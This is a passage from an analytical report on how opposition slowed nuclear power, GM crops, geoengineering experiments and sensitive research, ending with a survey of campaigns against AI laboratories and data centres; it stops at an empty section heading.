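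Much of the early fall in costs probably had little to do with experience. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the first American reactors were demonstration plants, often of a few tens of megawatts. Their costs are a poor guide to those of the 1,000-megawatt plants of the 1970s. Pielke notes that in Japan, a 10-megawatt reactor begun in 1960 cost roughly $12,400 per kilowatt, while larger plants begun by the late 1970s cost $1,300 to $2,400. A large plant spreads the cost of its control room, security and engineering over far more output, so the cost per kilowatt would have dropped even if nobody had learned anything.

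The low American costs of the mid-1960s are misleading for another reason. In 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than coal there. Manufacturers sold 13 plants on such "turnkey" terms, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978). The electricity companies reported what they had paid, but the manufacturers had spent far more. Part of what looks like learning on Lang's curve was therefore a sales promotion, and the later rise looks steeper because the promotion ended.

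The learning rate also depends on how he measures experience. South Korea's is 33 percent per doubling of world capacity, but only 12 percent per doubling of its own. World capacity grew slowly while South Korea was building quickly, so the same fall in cost was spread over fewer doublings.

Better data would still show the later rise in costs. Montgomery and Quirk show reported costs rising much faster than general inflation, from $217 per kilowatt for plants that opened in 1972, after most of the turnkey plants, to $560 for those that opened in 1976. In the published version of *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, Lang compares reactors with coal plants, which faced many of the same increases in wages, materials and environmental rules. The cost of coal plants less than doubled from 1968, while the cost of American reactors begun between 1968 and 1978 rose about sevenfold.

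### Costs in France, South Korea and China

Opponents had little influence over France's reactor programme, so it is a good test of whether opposition explains the rising costs. *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that the last four reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first ones, after inflation. Average construction time doubled from 63 to 126 months. Yet regulation had been stable, and one national company, EDF, ordered and built all the plants.

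Grubler blames the rising costs on the engineers' ambitions. They kept moving to larger reactors, replaced a proven American design with a French one, and stretched out construction to keep skilled people employed after the country had ordered too many plants. He thinks safety improvements added little to the costs. He also suggests that rising costs may be intrinsic to such a large and complex technology.

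However, Grubler had to infer the cost of each reactor from yearly investment totals. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used figures that the national audit office published later. They found that costs rose by an average of 3.76 percent a year, compared with 8.97 percent on Grubler's estimates, and that the most expensive pair of reactors cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Koomey and colleagues, who include Grubler, reply that the auditors left out €10 billion of construction costs from a total of €83 billion.

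Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor. This is some of the best evidence that nuclear builders learn from experience. However, it rests on only 29 pairs of reactors, and their size, construction time and place in the sequence all rose together. Reactors with better safety records tended to cost more, which suggests that Grubler may have dismissed safety as a factor in cost too quickly.

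Lovering and colleagues went further and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Their strongest example is South Korea, where a single company built a series of similar plants. According to Pielke, costs there fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, then rose slightly. Koomey and colleagues point out that the company supplied the figures and that nobody had independently audited them. They add that costs in almost every other country rose from the 1970s onwards.

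China is a second example. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. Stable rules helped, as did replacing imported parts with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much. But Liu, the lead researcher, cautions in *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* (2025) that most of the savings came with the first few units and that newer designs have pushed costs up again. Costs need not rise sharply, but even in favourable conditions they have not kept falling by 20 or 30 percent with every doubling.

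### Why American costs rose so much more

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates a learning rate of −115 percent for 107 American plants, meaning that costs rose as more were built. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Later plants also faced later rules, however, so experience may have produced some savings that other cost increases outweighed.

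Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of one common type of plant to find out why it rose. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The reactor model stayed the same, but engineers redesigned other parts of the plant to meet new requirements, and workers redid finished work. In one set of interviews, skilled workers said they were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

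They then looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30 percent of its cost increase up to 2017 to safety staff interrupting construction, another 30 percent to design changes, and most of the rest to worsening productivity on site. These shares depend on judgement, since a safety rule can also prompt a redesign or leave a crew waiting. The building's direct costs are only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's total.

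Reactor costs around the time of the Three Mile Island accident are a clearer sign of what regulation did. Pielke, using data from Lovering and colleagues, reports that reactors under construction when the accident happened in March 1979 ended up with a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. These figures exclude interest, so it cannot explain the difference. Rules had also been multiplying before the accident, and the number of guides from the regulator rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

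Changing regulation therefore seems the best single explanation for the rise in American costs, but it raised them so much because companies were building complicated plants with unfinished designs and often managing the work badly. The French experience suggests that costs would have risen somewhat anyway. Lost construction experience is a poor explanation for the rise, since costs climbed fastest while companies were finishing dozens of reactors. It better explains why starting to build again at Vogtle was so hard.

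It is less certain how much of this the opponents caused. Montgomery and Quirk thought that shortages of equipment and skilled staff had caused most of the increase before 1970, and that rule changes won by intervenors were the main cause afterwards. They based this view on their reading of the history and did not test it statistically. Cohen, who studied licensing, put more weight on the regulator's own doubts about safety.

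### Research money, patents and students

Governments can spend heavily on nuclear research before they have many plants. According to Grubler, France had spent about $20 billion (in 2008 dollars) on civilian nuclear research by 1969, when it had only three commercial-scale reactors. But politicians are much less willing to pay for research when they expect no plants to follow. In 1974 the member countries of the International Energy Agency, a group of mostly wealthy oil importers, spent about three quarters of their public energy research money on nuclear technology. By the late 2010s that share had fallen to about a fifth.

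The American cut was especially deep. In February 1993 President Clinton listed nuclear power research among programmes the country no longer needed, and by 1998 federal money for new reactor research had fallen almost to nothing. It later recovered, and Eash-Gates and colleagues rank American public spending on nuclear research second among the agency's members. Opposition was only one reason for the cuts. After oil became cheap in 1986, many governments lost interest in energy research of every kind. Japan and France, which were still building reactors, kept much larger programmes in the 1990s, though this may be because governments that favour nuclear power tend to fund both plants and research.

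Patents give more direct evidence that construction and invention go together. The economist Michel Berthélemy counted reactor patents in twelve wealthy countries from 1974 to 2008. Inventors filed more when companies were building more plants and when governments spent more on research, and fewer when companies cancelled plants. Safety inspections were associated with more patents, and temporary shutdown orders with fewer, so regulation may have encouraged some inventions even as it made plants more expensive. These are correlations, and a country's enthusiasm for nuclear power could explain several of them.

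Students responded to the job market too. Undergraduate enrollment in nuclear engineering at American universities fell from about 1,500 in 1992 to about 500 by the end of the decade. Enrollment rose again in the 2000s, when companies began planning new plants.

### Three cancelled reactors

The halt in orders especially harmed research on breeder reactors, which turn common uranium into plutonium and can produce more fuel than they use. Breeders are expensive, so they make economic sense only if ordinary reactors use up the cheap uranium. French planners once expected to have 80 ordinary reactors and 20 breeders by 2000, supplying 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, but the country used about 430. With fewer ordinary reactors worldwide, uranium stayed plentiful, which weakened the main argument for breeders. Breeders also worried people who had no objection to ordinary plants, because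 plutonium can be used in bombs.

The American government planned a demonstration breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. Environmentalists won a court ruling in 1973 that required an environmental statement for the whole breeder programme. President Carter tried to cancel the reactor in 1977 because he feared that trade in plutonium would spread nuclear weapons, but Congress kept funding it. The estimated cost rose from about $700 million to more than $3 billion. Environmental groups and conservative taxpayers' groups lobbied together against the reactor, and the Senate ended its funding in October 1983. Cost was probably the decisive reason, since Congress had resisted the weapons argument for six years. The campaigners contributed mainly by bringing together people who opposed the project for different reasons.

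Weapons concerns mattered more for the Integral Fast Reactor, which Argonne National Laboratory began developing in 1984. Its engineers wanted to recycle the fuel on site without separating pure plutonium. In a 1986 test they cut the power to the cooling pumps of a smaller reactor in Idaho, and it shut itself down without damage. Congress nevertheless ended the programme in 1994 at the Clinton administration's request. John Kerry, who led the opposition in the Senate, argued that the technology would undermine efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Opponents also called the programme a waste of money, but supporters replied that closing it would cost about as much as finishing it. Anti-nuclear and arms-control groups backed the cancellation. No electricity company was waiting to buy the reactor, so the programme had few powerful defenders outside the laboratory.

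Campaigners had their greatest influence on Superphénix, the experimental French breeder at Creys-Malville where the violent protest of 1977 took place. It began supplying electricity in 1986 but operated for only 53 months over the next twelve years. Technical faults kept it idle for 25 months, and legal and administrative procedures for 66. In 1997 the Socialists agreed to close the reactor as part of an electoral pact with the Greens, and the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced its closure soon after taking office. He cited the cost, which national auditors had put at about 60 billion francs. Weapons concerns had little influence, since France already had a nuclear arsenal. The Greens gave the government a political reason to close the reactor, but its poor record made the closure easier to justify. The same government left the country's ordinary reactors running.

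Work on such reactors continued elsewhere. Russia has operated a large breeder at Beloyarsk since 1980. In 2024 TerraPower, an American company founded by Bill Gates, broke ground in Wyoming on a sodium-cooled reactor designed to use metal fuel, as Argonne's did, but without recycling it on site. Cancelling the Integral Fast Reactor seems to have delayed that part of the project, the sodium-cooled reactor with metal fuel, by about 30 years rather than ended it.

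## Pressure without a law: modified crops, climate experiments and wary scientists

Opponents of embryo research and nuclear power worked mainly through governments, which can withhold money or refuse a licence. Research can also slow down without a ban or a budget cut. Companies stop developing products that shops won't sell, universities lose the partners they need for an experiment, and scientists drop topics that seem likely to get them into trouble.

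### How European shops and ministers turned against modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, traditionally by inserting a gene from another species. Most early GM crops were meant to help farmers, for example by surviving a weedkiller that kills the plants around them. Critics in 1990s Europe called them "Frankenfoods". According to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), the critics feared that the crops would cause allergies and antibiotic resistance, give seed companies power over farmers, and spread modified genes to other plants.

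Supermarkets were a good target for these critics. They gained very little from selling GM soya or maize, because the savings went mostly to farmers, and they risked losing worried customers to competitors. British supermarkets began taking GM ingredients out of their own-brand foods in 1998 and 1999, and large food makers did the same, without waiting for a regulator to find the ingredients unsafe.

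European governments also stopped approving new crops. The last approval for planting came in October 1998. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) reports that the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed in June 1999 to suspend applications until the European Union (EU) had stricter rules on safety, labelling and traceability. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. People call this a de facto moratorium because the ministers left applications undecided without passing a ban. It lasted until 2004.

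ECVC (2026), a federation of small farmers, credits the strict rules of the early 2000s to a large mobilisation of farmers and citizens. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protests made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. His estimate is a personal judgement based on a few hours' reading per case, and he says he has taken part in protests against AI. The "mad cow" scandal had also recently damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators, so some hostility to modified crops would probably have existed without any campaign.

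### Field trials and company research

The moratorium covered the sale and planting of new crops, but scientists could still apply to test them outdoors. Developing a GM crop takes 8 to 12 years, however, and field trials are one of the expensive steps. A company has little reason to pay for a trial if it doubts it will ever be allowed to sell the crop, or that anyone will buy it.

| | New field trials notified in the EU |
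|---|---|
| 1998 | 254 |
| 2001 | 61 |
| 2002 | about 33 |
| 2014–2018 | about 10 a year |

The first three figures come from GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a campaign site's reprint of a news report in *Nature Biotechnology*. American scientists were filing between 900 and 1,100 notices a year at the time, but each covered only one year, while a European notice covered 2.6 years on average. If each European notice counts as 2.6 yearly trials, Europe had about 660 in 1998 and 160 in 2001. On this rough calculation, Europe's total fell from about two-thirds of the American level to about a sixth.

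Lheureux and Menrad report that trials of GM crops were still increasing in the United States, so a general loss of interest in the crops can't explain the fall in Europe. It can explain part of the decline in trials of plants with better nutrients or industrial uses. Those trials had been declining in both the United States and Europe since the mid-1990s, because such plants were costly to produce and keep separate.

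The European Commission's researchers also asked companies and institutes about their projects. Two-thirds of the large companies had cancelled at least one GM project since 1998, mainly citing unclear rules, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Up to a quarter of universities and public institutes had dropped projects too, though they more often cited a lack of funding or doubts about whether the science would work. A large company could easily have cancelled one project anyway, and we have no matching figure for American firms. Still, the companies' reasons fit the timing of the fall in trials.

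Some of the missing research moved abroad. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reported that large companies had moved research and trials outside the EU, while small and medium-sized ones had withdrawn from innovative plant research. Joyce Tait, an innovation researcher at Edinburgh University, expected companies to move their research headquarters too, especially if they saw their "staff facing public hostility over what they do for a living". As with embryonic stem cells, the world therefore lost less research than the European decline suggests.

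Opponents who feared the power of big seed companies may have increased it, since a big company could survive the wait or leave. The evidence for this is thin. CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU* attributes 65 percent of all trials to multinationals and only 6 percent to small and medium-sized companies, but these shares include the years before the moratorium, so small companies were already rare.

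Trials recovered only partly after Europe's new rules were in place, and then collapsed again, though officials had expected a recovery. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counted 868 notifications between 2002 and 2018, about half the number from the previous decade. Over the last eight years of that period, the yearly number fell by 89 percent to about ten, which implies around 90 in about 2010.

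After the moratorium ended, buyers did not return and approval was still difficult. By 2018 the EU had approved about 100 GM plants for food and 100 for animal feed, but only three for cultivation, all of them maize, so Europe was importing crops that its farmers could not grow. Farmers in Spain and Portugal planted about 121,000 hectares of GM maize that year, out of 192 million hectares of GM crops worldwide.

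Direct action also discouraged trials and planting. *The history of GM crops in Italy* reports that activists in France vandalised many fields of GM maize in the years before the government banned GM cultivation in 2014. Dutch politicians generally favoured the technology, but fear of protests blocked field trials there. The trial counts cannot separate the effects of vandals, regulators and shops on the second collapse.

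Ichim argues that the public has since become much less hostile, because the share of Europeans who said they worried about GM ingredients fell from 63 percent in 2005 to 27 percent in 2019. But GM ingredients hardly moved in the ranking of food worries, from seventh out of 14 to eighth out of 15. Either people had become less worried about food in general or the two surveys measured worry differently, and neither would mean that GM food in particular had become popular.

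### Gene editing as a second bypass

Gene editing gave plant breeders a way around objections, much as iPS cells had for stem cell researchers. Tools such as CRISPR let them change or switch off a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, the practice that had inspired the comparison with Frankenstein.

The courts closed this route for several years. Nine French organisations had asked their government to ban a weedkiller-resistant oilseed rape that breeders made by mutagenesis (causing mutations and keeping the useful ones). Older plants of this kind were exempt from the GM rules. The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the rules for GM organisms. The ruling applied to field experiments as well as products for sale, according to *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques*.

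Researchers in Europe used gene editing even though EU law treated it like older methods of genetic modification. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* found that potatoes were the most commonly tested crop in Europe and that most of them were gene-edited. In Italy, farmers and scientists persuaded the government to allow field tests of gene-edited plants after it had effectively banned GM trials for two decades. Italian politicians had evidently come to see gene editing as more acceptable than the older methods.

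On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that separates them. It covers plants that scientists make with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs), and puts them in two categories. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* and Último Segundo describe the main differences:

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | A few changes that could also arise in conventional breeding | More than 20 changes, or an excluded trait |
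| Risk assessment and authorisation | No, once officials verify the category | Yes |
| Label on food | No | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming | No | No |

The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission will not apply it until 17 July 2028. The old GM rules cover gene-edited plants until then. Officials still have to decide what information breeders must supply to prove a plant belongs in NGT-1. If the timetable holds, the court's ruling will have kept these plants under the GM rules for almost ten years.

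Opponents won one important exclusion, which is that plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1. Weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance made up 53 percent of the traits tested in the trials that Lheureux and Menrad studied, so the new route excludes much of what seed companies wanted to sell in the 1990s. It favours crops such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes, which are harder to campaign against.

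Many campaigners reply that gene editing is the same technology under a new name. ECVC calls the plants "GMO-NGT", and Friends of the Earth Europe calls them "new GMOs". ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of the industry, argued in *EU, stop fooling yourself* that NGTs make up nearly all the genetic modification techniques now in use, and that the law exempts most of the resulting plants from risk checks. Detlef Weigel, a plant biologist at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, told Último Segundo that there is no convincing scientific reason to treat an edited plant as a classic GM one if it contains no foreign DNA and all its changes could occur naturally.

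The opponents are right that breeders use genetic engineering in both cases, but this doesn't tell us how risky the plants are. Gerd Winter, a law professor who wrote a legal complaint against the new rules, has a better argument. He says in taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* that counting changes is misleading, because a small change in DNA can have a large effect on the plant. He is right, and this makes the limit of 20 changes look arbitrary. But small mutations that arise in ordinary breeding can also have large effects, and nobody counts those. Applied consistently, his argument would require stricter checks on many conventional crops too, or a rule based on what each new plant does.

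Some objections to gene-edited crops have nothing to do with foreign genes. Companies can patent many edited plants, and small farmers fear these patents as much as they feared those on older GM seeds. Organic growers worry that they will lose their certification if pollen from unlabelled crops reaches their fields. iPS cells satisfied religious opponents of embryonic stem cell research better than gene editing has satisfied critics of GM crops, because making iPS cells destroys no embryos.

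The earlier campaign also created businesses with a stake in keeping the old rules. According to SAFE's *NGT regulation is a real threat to consumer protection* (2026), more than 350 companies, including the large German retailer REWE, asked for labels on all edited plants. A company that sells food as GM-free needs to know which ingredients qualify. In September 2026, eight such companies and four farming associations asked an EU court to annul the law, taz reported. Slovakia has sued separately, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

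### The balloon that never flew in Sweden

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Scientists need a site and willing partners to run experiments on it, and opponents have put pressure on both.

The best-known method copies large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft or balloons would release particles into the stratosphere, above the weather, to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the benefit at roughly a thousand times as much by the middle of the century. It considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, though it lists damage to the ozone layer, shifts in rainfall and unforeseen effects.

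For a long time most climate scientists avoided geoengineering. Many feared a moral hazard, meaning that people would do less to cut emissions if they expected a technical fix. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an article that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

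The jump suggests that a norm among scientists had been holding back work that was legal and cheap. Crutzen had not invented a new method, and researchers need no permit to model the stratosphere on a computer. Some of the growth would probably have come without him, since concern about climate change was rising quickly. But a less famous scientist would have risked more by writing the same article, and AI Impacts concludes that his status helped him break the taboo.

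Outdoor experiments went differently. In September 2011, British scientists announced SPICE, an equipment test that would pump water up a hose to a balloon. They postponed it within weeks, partly because they expected opposition. On the day of the postponement, the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter against the "Trojan Hose", which more than 50 groups eventually signed. The team cancelled the test in April 2012. The team's leader blamed a conflict of interest, because several engineers had applied for a patent on a similar balloon. Harrison thinks public pressure was a smaller factor.

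Pressure mattered more for SCoPEx, a Harvard University experiment funded by foundations and several billionaires. The researchers wanted to release a small amount of reflective particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. They planned to begin in 2021 with a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any particles.

In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, joined Swedish environmental groups in an open letter demanding that Harvard cancel the project. They cited moral hazard and "risks of catastrophic consequences". Newspapers covered the dispute widely, often as a contest between an Indigenous people and a rich American university backed by Bill Gates. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew.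 The researchers never rescheduled the flight, and in 2024 Harvard ended the project.

Harrison estimates the campaign's influence on the cancellation at 30 to 60 percent, compared with 10 to 30 percent for SPICE. These ranges are also guesses, but the higher one is plausible because the hold came weeks after the letter and there was no patent dispute to explain it. Harrison, who wanted to know whether protest could slow AI, adds that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily.

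### Missing evidence as a reason to block tests

Opponents of the Swedish flight objected to where the research might lead. Their case did not depend on the flight itself harming the climate, which it could hardly have done. A campaign that stops a small test can also prevent everything that would have followed from it, and it needs far fewer people than a campaign against a programme that a powerful government has already begun.

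Large countries are unwilling to use geoengineering because nobody has measured its risks outdoors. Opponents cite these unknown risks when they argue against outdoor tests, and blocking the tests can keep the risks unknown. AI Impacts considers this cycle the most effective obstacle to using the technology. Government funders are also cautious, because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and the major international climate reports do not recommend experiments.

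The United Nations Environment Programme said in September 2026 that current evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a response to climate change. It cited major gaps in knowledge, uncertain social effects and the lack of any system of international control (Mathur, 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*). Opponents stopped experiments that would have filled some of these gaps in knowledge, although nobody can say how many.

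The circle is only part of the explanation. A balloon carrying a few kilograms of particles can show how they clump together and react with ozone, but not how a worldwide layer would change rainfall in India. Only models, volcanic eruptions or actual use can provide evidence about that. Many opponents also believe that governments could never agree on who should control the temperature. For them, a successful test would make matters worse by bringing the technology closer to use, so their position does not depend on the missing evidence.

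David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago who helped lead SCoPEx, now thinks the evidence is fairly good. In *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), he says that researchers have had ample reason to look for serious new risks for 25 years and have found very few. He wants a trusted assessment of existing science more than new science. If he is right, distrust is a bigger obstacle than lost experiments. But he has long supported the research, and scientists who have hardly been able to work outdoors cannot rule out problems that only outdoor work would reveal.

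### Outdoor releases and bans since SCoPEx

While universities avoided outdoor experiments, people with less to lose went ahead with them. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico carrying less than 10 grams of sulphur each, and sold "cooling credits" for its releases. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023. The company continued elsewhere, and by 2025 it had reported releasing a total of about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. That contains about 50 kilograms of sulphur, which by Harrison's figure for aircraft emissions is about what one airliner emits in eight hours.

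An independent researcher in Britain also released particles in 2021 and 2022, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and did not try to measure their effect on the air. These releases were far too small to cool anything and taught scientists very little. The pressure had worked best against Harvard's researchers, who were the most likely to collect useful evidence, because Harvard had an advisory committee, a Swedish partner and a reputation to protect.

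Governments have since moved in different directions. In 2025 Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to alter the weather, the climate or the intensity of sunlight. That year the British research agency ARIA announced funding for small outdoor experiments. By October 2026 the EU had offered €35 million for research on how to detect geoengineering and trace who was doing it, out of concern that a government or company might act without international agreement. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology to gain a strategic advantage, and that rules have not kept up.

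The taboo on discussing geoengineering has weakened further. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberately intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which urged governments to stop funding such research. One of the summit's organisers explained the change by saying that the existing approach to climate change had failed. Geoengineering gained support without a successful outdoor test because the existing approach was looking worse.

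### Scientists who censor themselves

A chilling effect occurs when researchers avoid a lawful topic because they fear controversy or the loss of funding. This kind of slowdown is very hard to measure because a scientist who decides not to propose a study usually tells nobody, whereas a supermarket that rejects modified food or a host that rejects a climate experiment can do so publicly.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied a case in which no scientist lost funding. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, but a congressional staff member mistakenly sent him a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants were for research on sex, drug use and other behaviour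 related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew none.

Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers by telephone for about an hour each. She chose them at random within groups, so that they would vary in seniority, type of employer and how prominently Congress had criticised them. She used the interviews to design an online survey, which she sent to all 162 researchers involved in the affair, and 82 of them (51 percent) replied.

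| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later grant applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Changed job or career | 4 people |

Most researchers who removed words were trying to continue the same research without attracting attention. They deleted terms such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" because they assumed whoever compiled the list had found them by searching a public database of grants. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended such changes, and in a few cases their advice amounted to proposing a different project.

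The researchers who reframed or dropped studies changed which research got done. One stopped studying single people and sexual minorities and studied married heterosexual couples instead. Others avoided studying abortion, condom use or childhood sexual abuse. Of the four who changed careers, two moved to jobs that did not depend on grants, one went abroad and one left academic research.

Some researchers reacted with defiance. About 10 percent said they felt pride at being on the list, and another 37 percent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some of them became more determined to finish their work, although they too removed words from their applications. All but eight respondents had already applied to the NIH again, explaining that only federal grants were large enough for the projects they wanted to do.

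The survey relies on scientists' own accounts, and they may have misremembered the affair or exaggerated its effects. Researchers often drop projects for many reasons, and someone who disliked the politicians involved might have blamed them for a study that would have failed anyway. Kempner had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list, so she could not tell how many would have changed course without the controversy. She acknowledges that her study cannot establish cause and effect.

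The researchers who did not reply to the survey could have changed its results in either direction. Three refused to take part because they feared that a court or Congress might demand the data, which suggests that some of the most frightened are missing, but eight others were enthusiastic about the study. About 14 respondents, or 17 percent, said they had dropped work. Even if none of the 80 researchers who did not reply had dropped anything, those 14 would still be 9 percent of all 162 researchers, provided that they described their reasons correctly.

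Kempner could not check these answers by searching the NIH database to see whether funding for sex research had fallen, because the researchers had removed the controversial words from their grant titles and summaries. A later review, *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, also stresses that censorship is hard to detect. It cites surveys in which 9 to 25 percent of academics supported campaigns to dismiss colleagues who reported controversial findings, so scientists may have reason to fear their peers as well as politicians.

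Kempner also surveyed only people who had already won NIH grants, so a doctoral student who read about the list in 2003 and chose a safer subject would not appear in her results.

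## What campaigns against AI have slowed so far

Campaigners have asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models, legislators to restrain those companies, and town councils to reject AI data centers. The companies have kept training and legislators have passed only modest laws, but councils and voters have stopped dozens of data center projects.

### Letters, protests and bills

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

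No major laboratory agreed to pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter on the same occasion. OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, so it would probably have waited anyway.

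In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed nobody to slowing down. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again asked for a halt. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on building AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. No government has adopted the prohibition.

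Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest group PauseAI in 2023 to demand a treaty halting the training of the most powerful AI models until developers can show the models are safe. Its demonstrations have been small. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of releasing a Gemini model without the safety information it had promised. Sixty British lawmakers later signed a letter making the same complaint. Google had already released the model, so meeting the protesters' demand in full would not have delayed it. Members of Stop AI, a more confrontational group, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police arrested several of them.

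In the United States, people worried about AI safety put much of their effort into state laws. California's SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test it for catastrophic risks and be able to shut it down. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Neither law limits what a company may train. Campaigners did better at defending the states' right to regulate. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a clause meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

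Organised workers have had some success in limiting how companies use AI. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that stops studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The contract slowed the use of AI in scriptwriting but did not affect the laboratories that develop it.

### Why residents oppose data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised computers. The biggest data centres need as much electricity as a city, so developers describe a centre's size by the power it uses. One gigawatt (GW) can supply about 750,000 homes, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

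Neighbours mostly object to the data centre itself and its effect on their bills. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people almost always raised utility bills and data centres when he knocked on doors in northern Florida. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), complained that utility customers, not the developer, pay for new infrastructure. Others worry about water, noise, lost farmland and exhaust from the gas turbines that power some sites.

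Fear of AI also has some influence. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. But many opponents evidently don't want to slow the technology and would accept a data centre somewhere else, just as a family might accept a nuclear reactor somewhere else. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele 2026), a release from the property company JLL, reports that 79 percent of Americans support their country's leadership in AI, while only 14 percent support a data centre in their own community.

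The movement grew quickly. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks it, counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. On one weekend in July 2026, people held 142 protests in 42 states. An August poll found that 75 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the public had been roughly evenly split.

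### Refusals by councils and pauses by states

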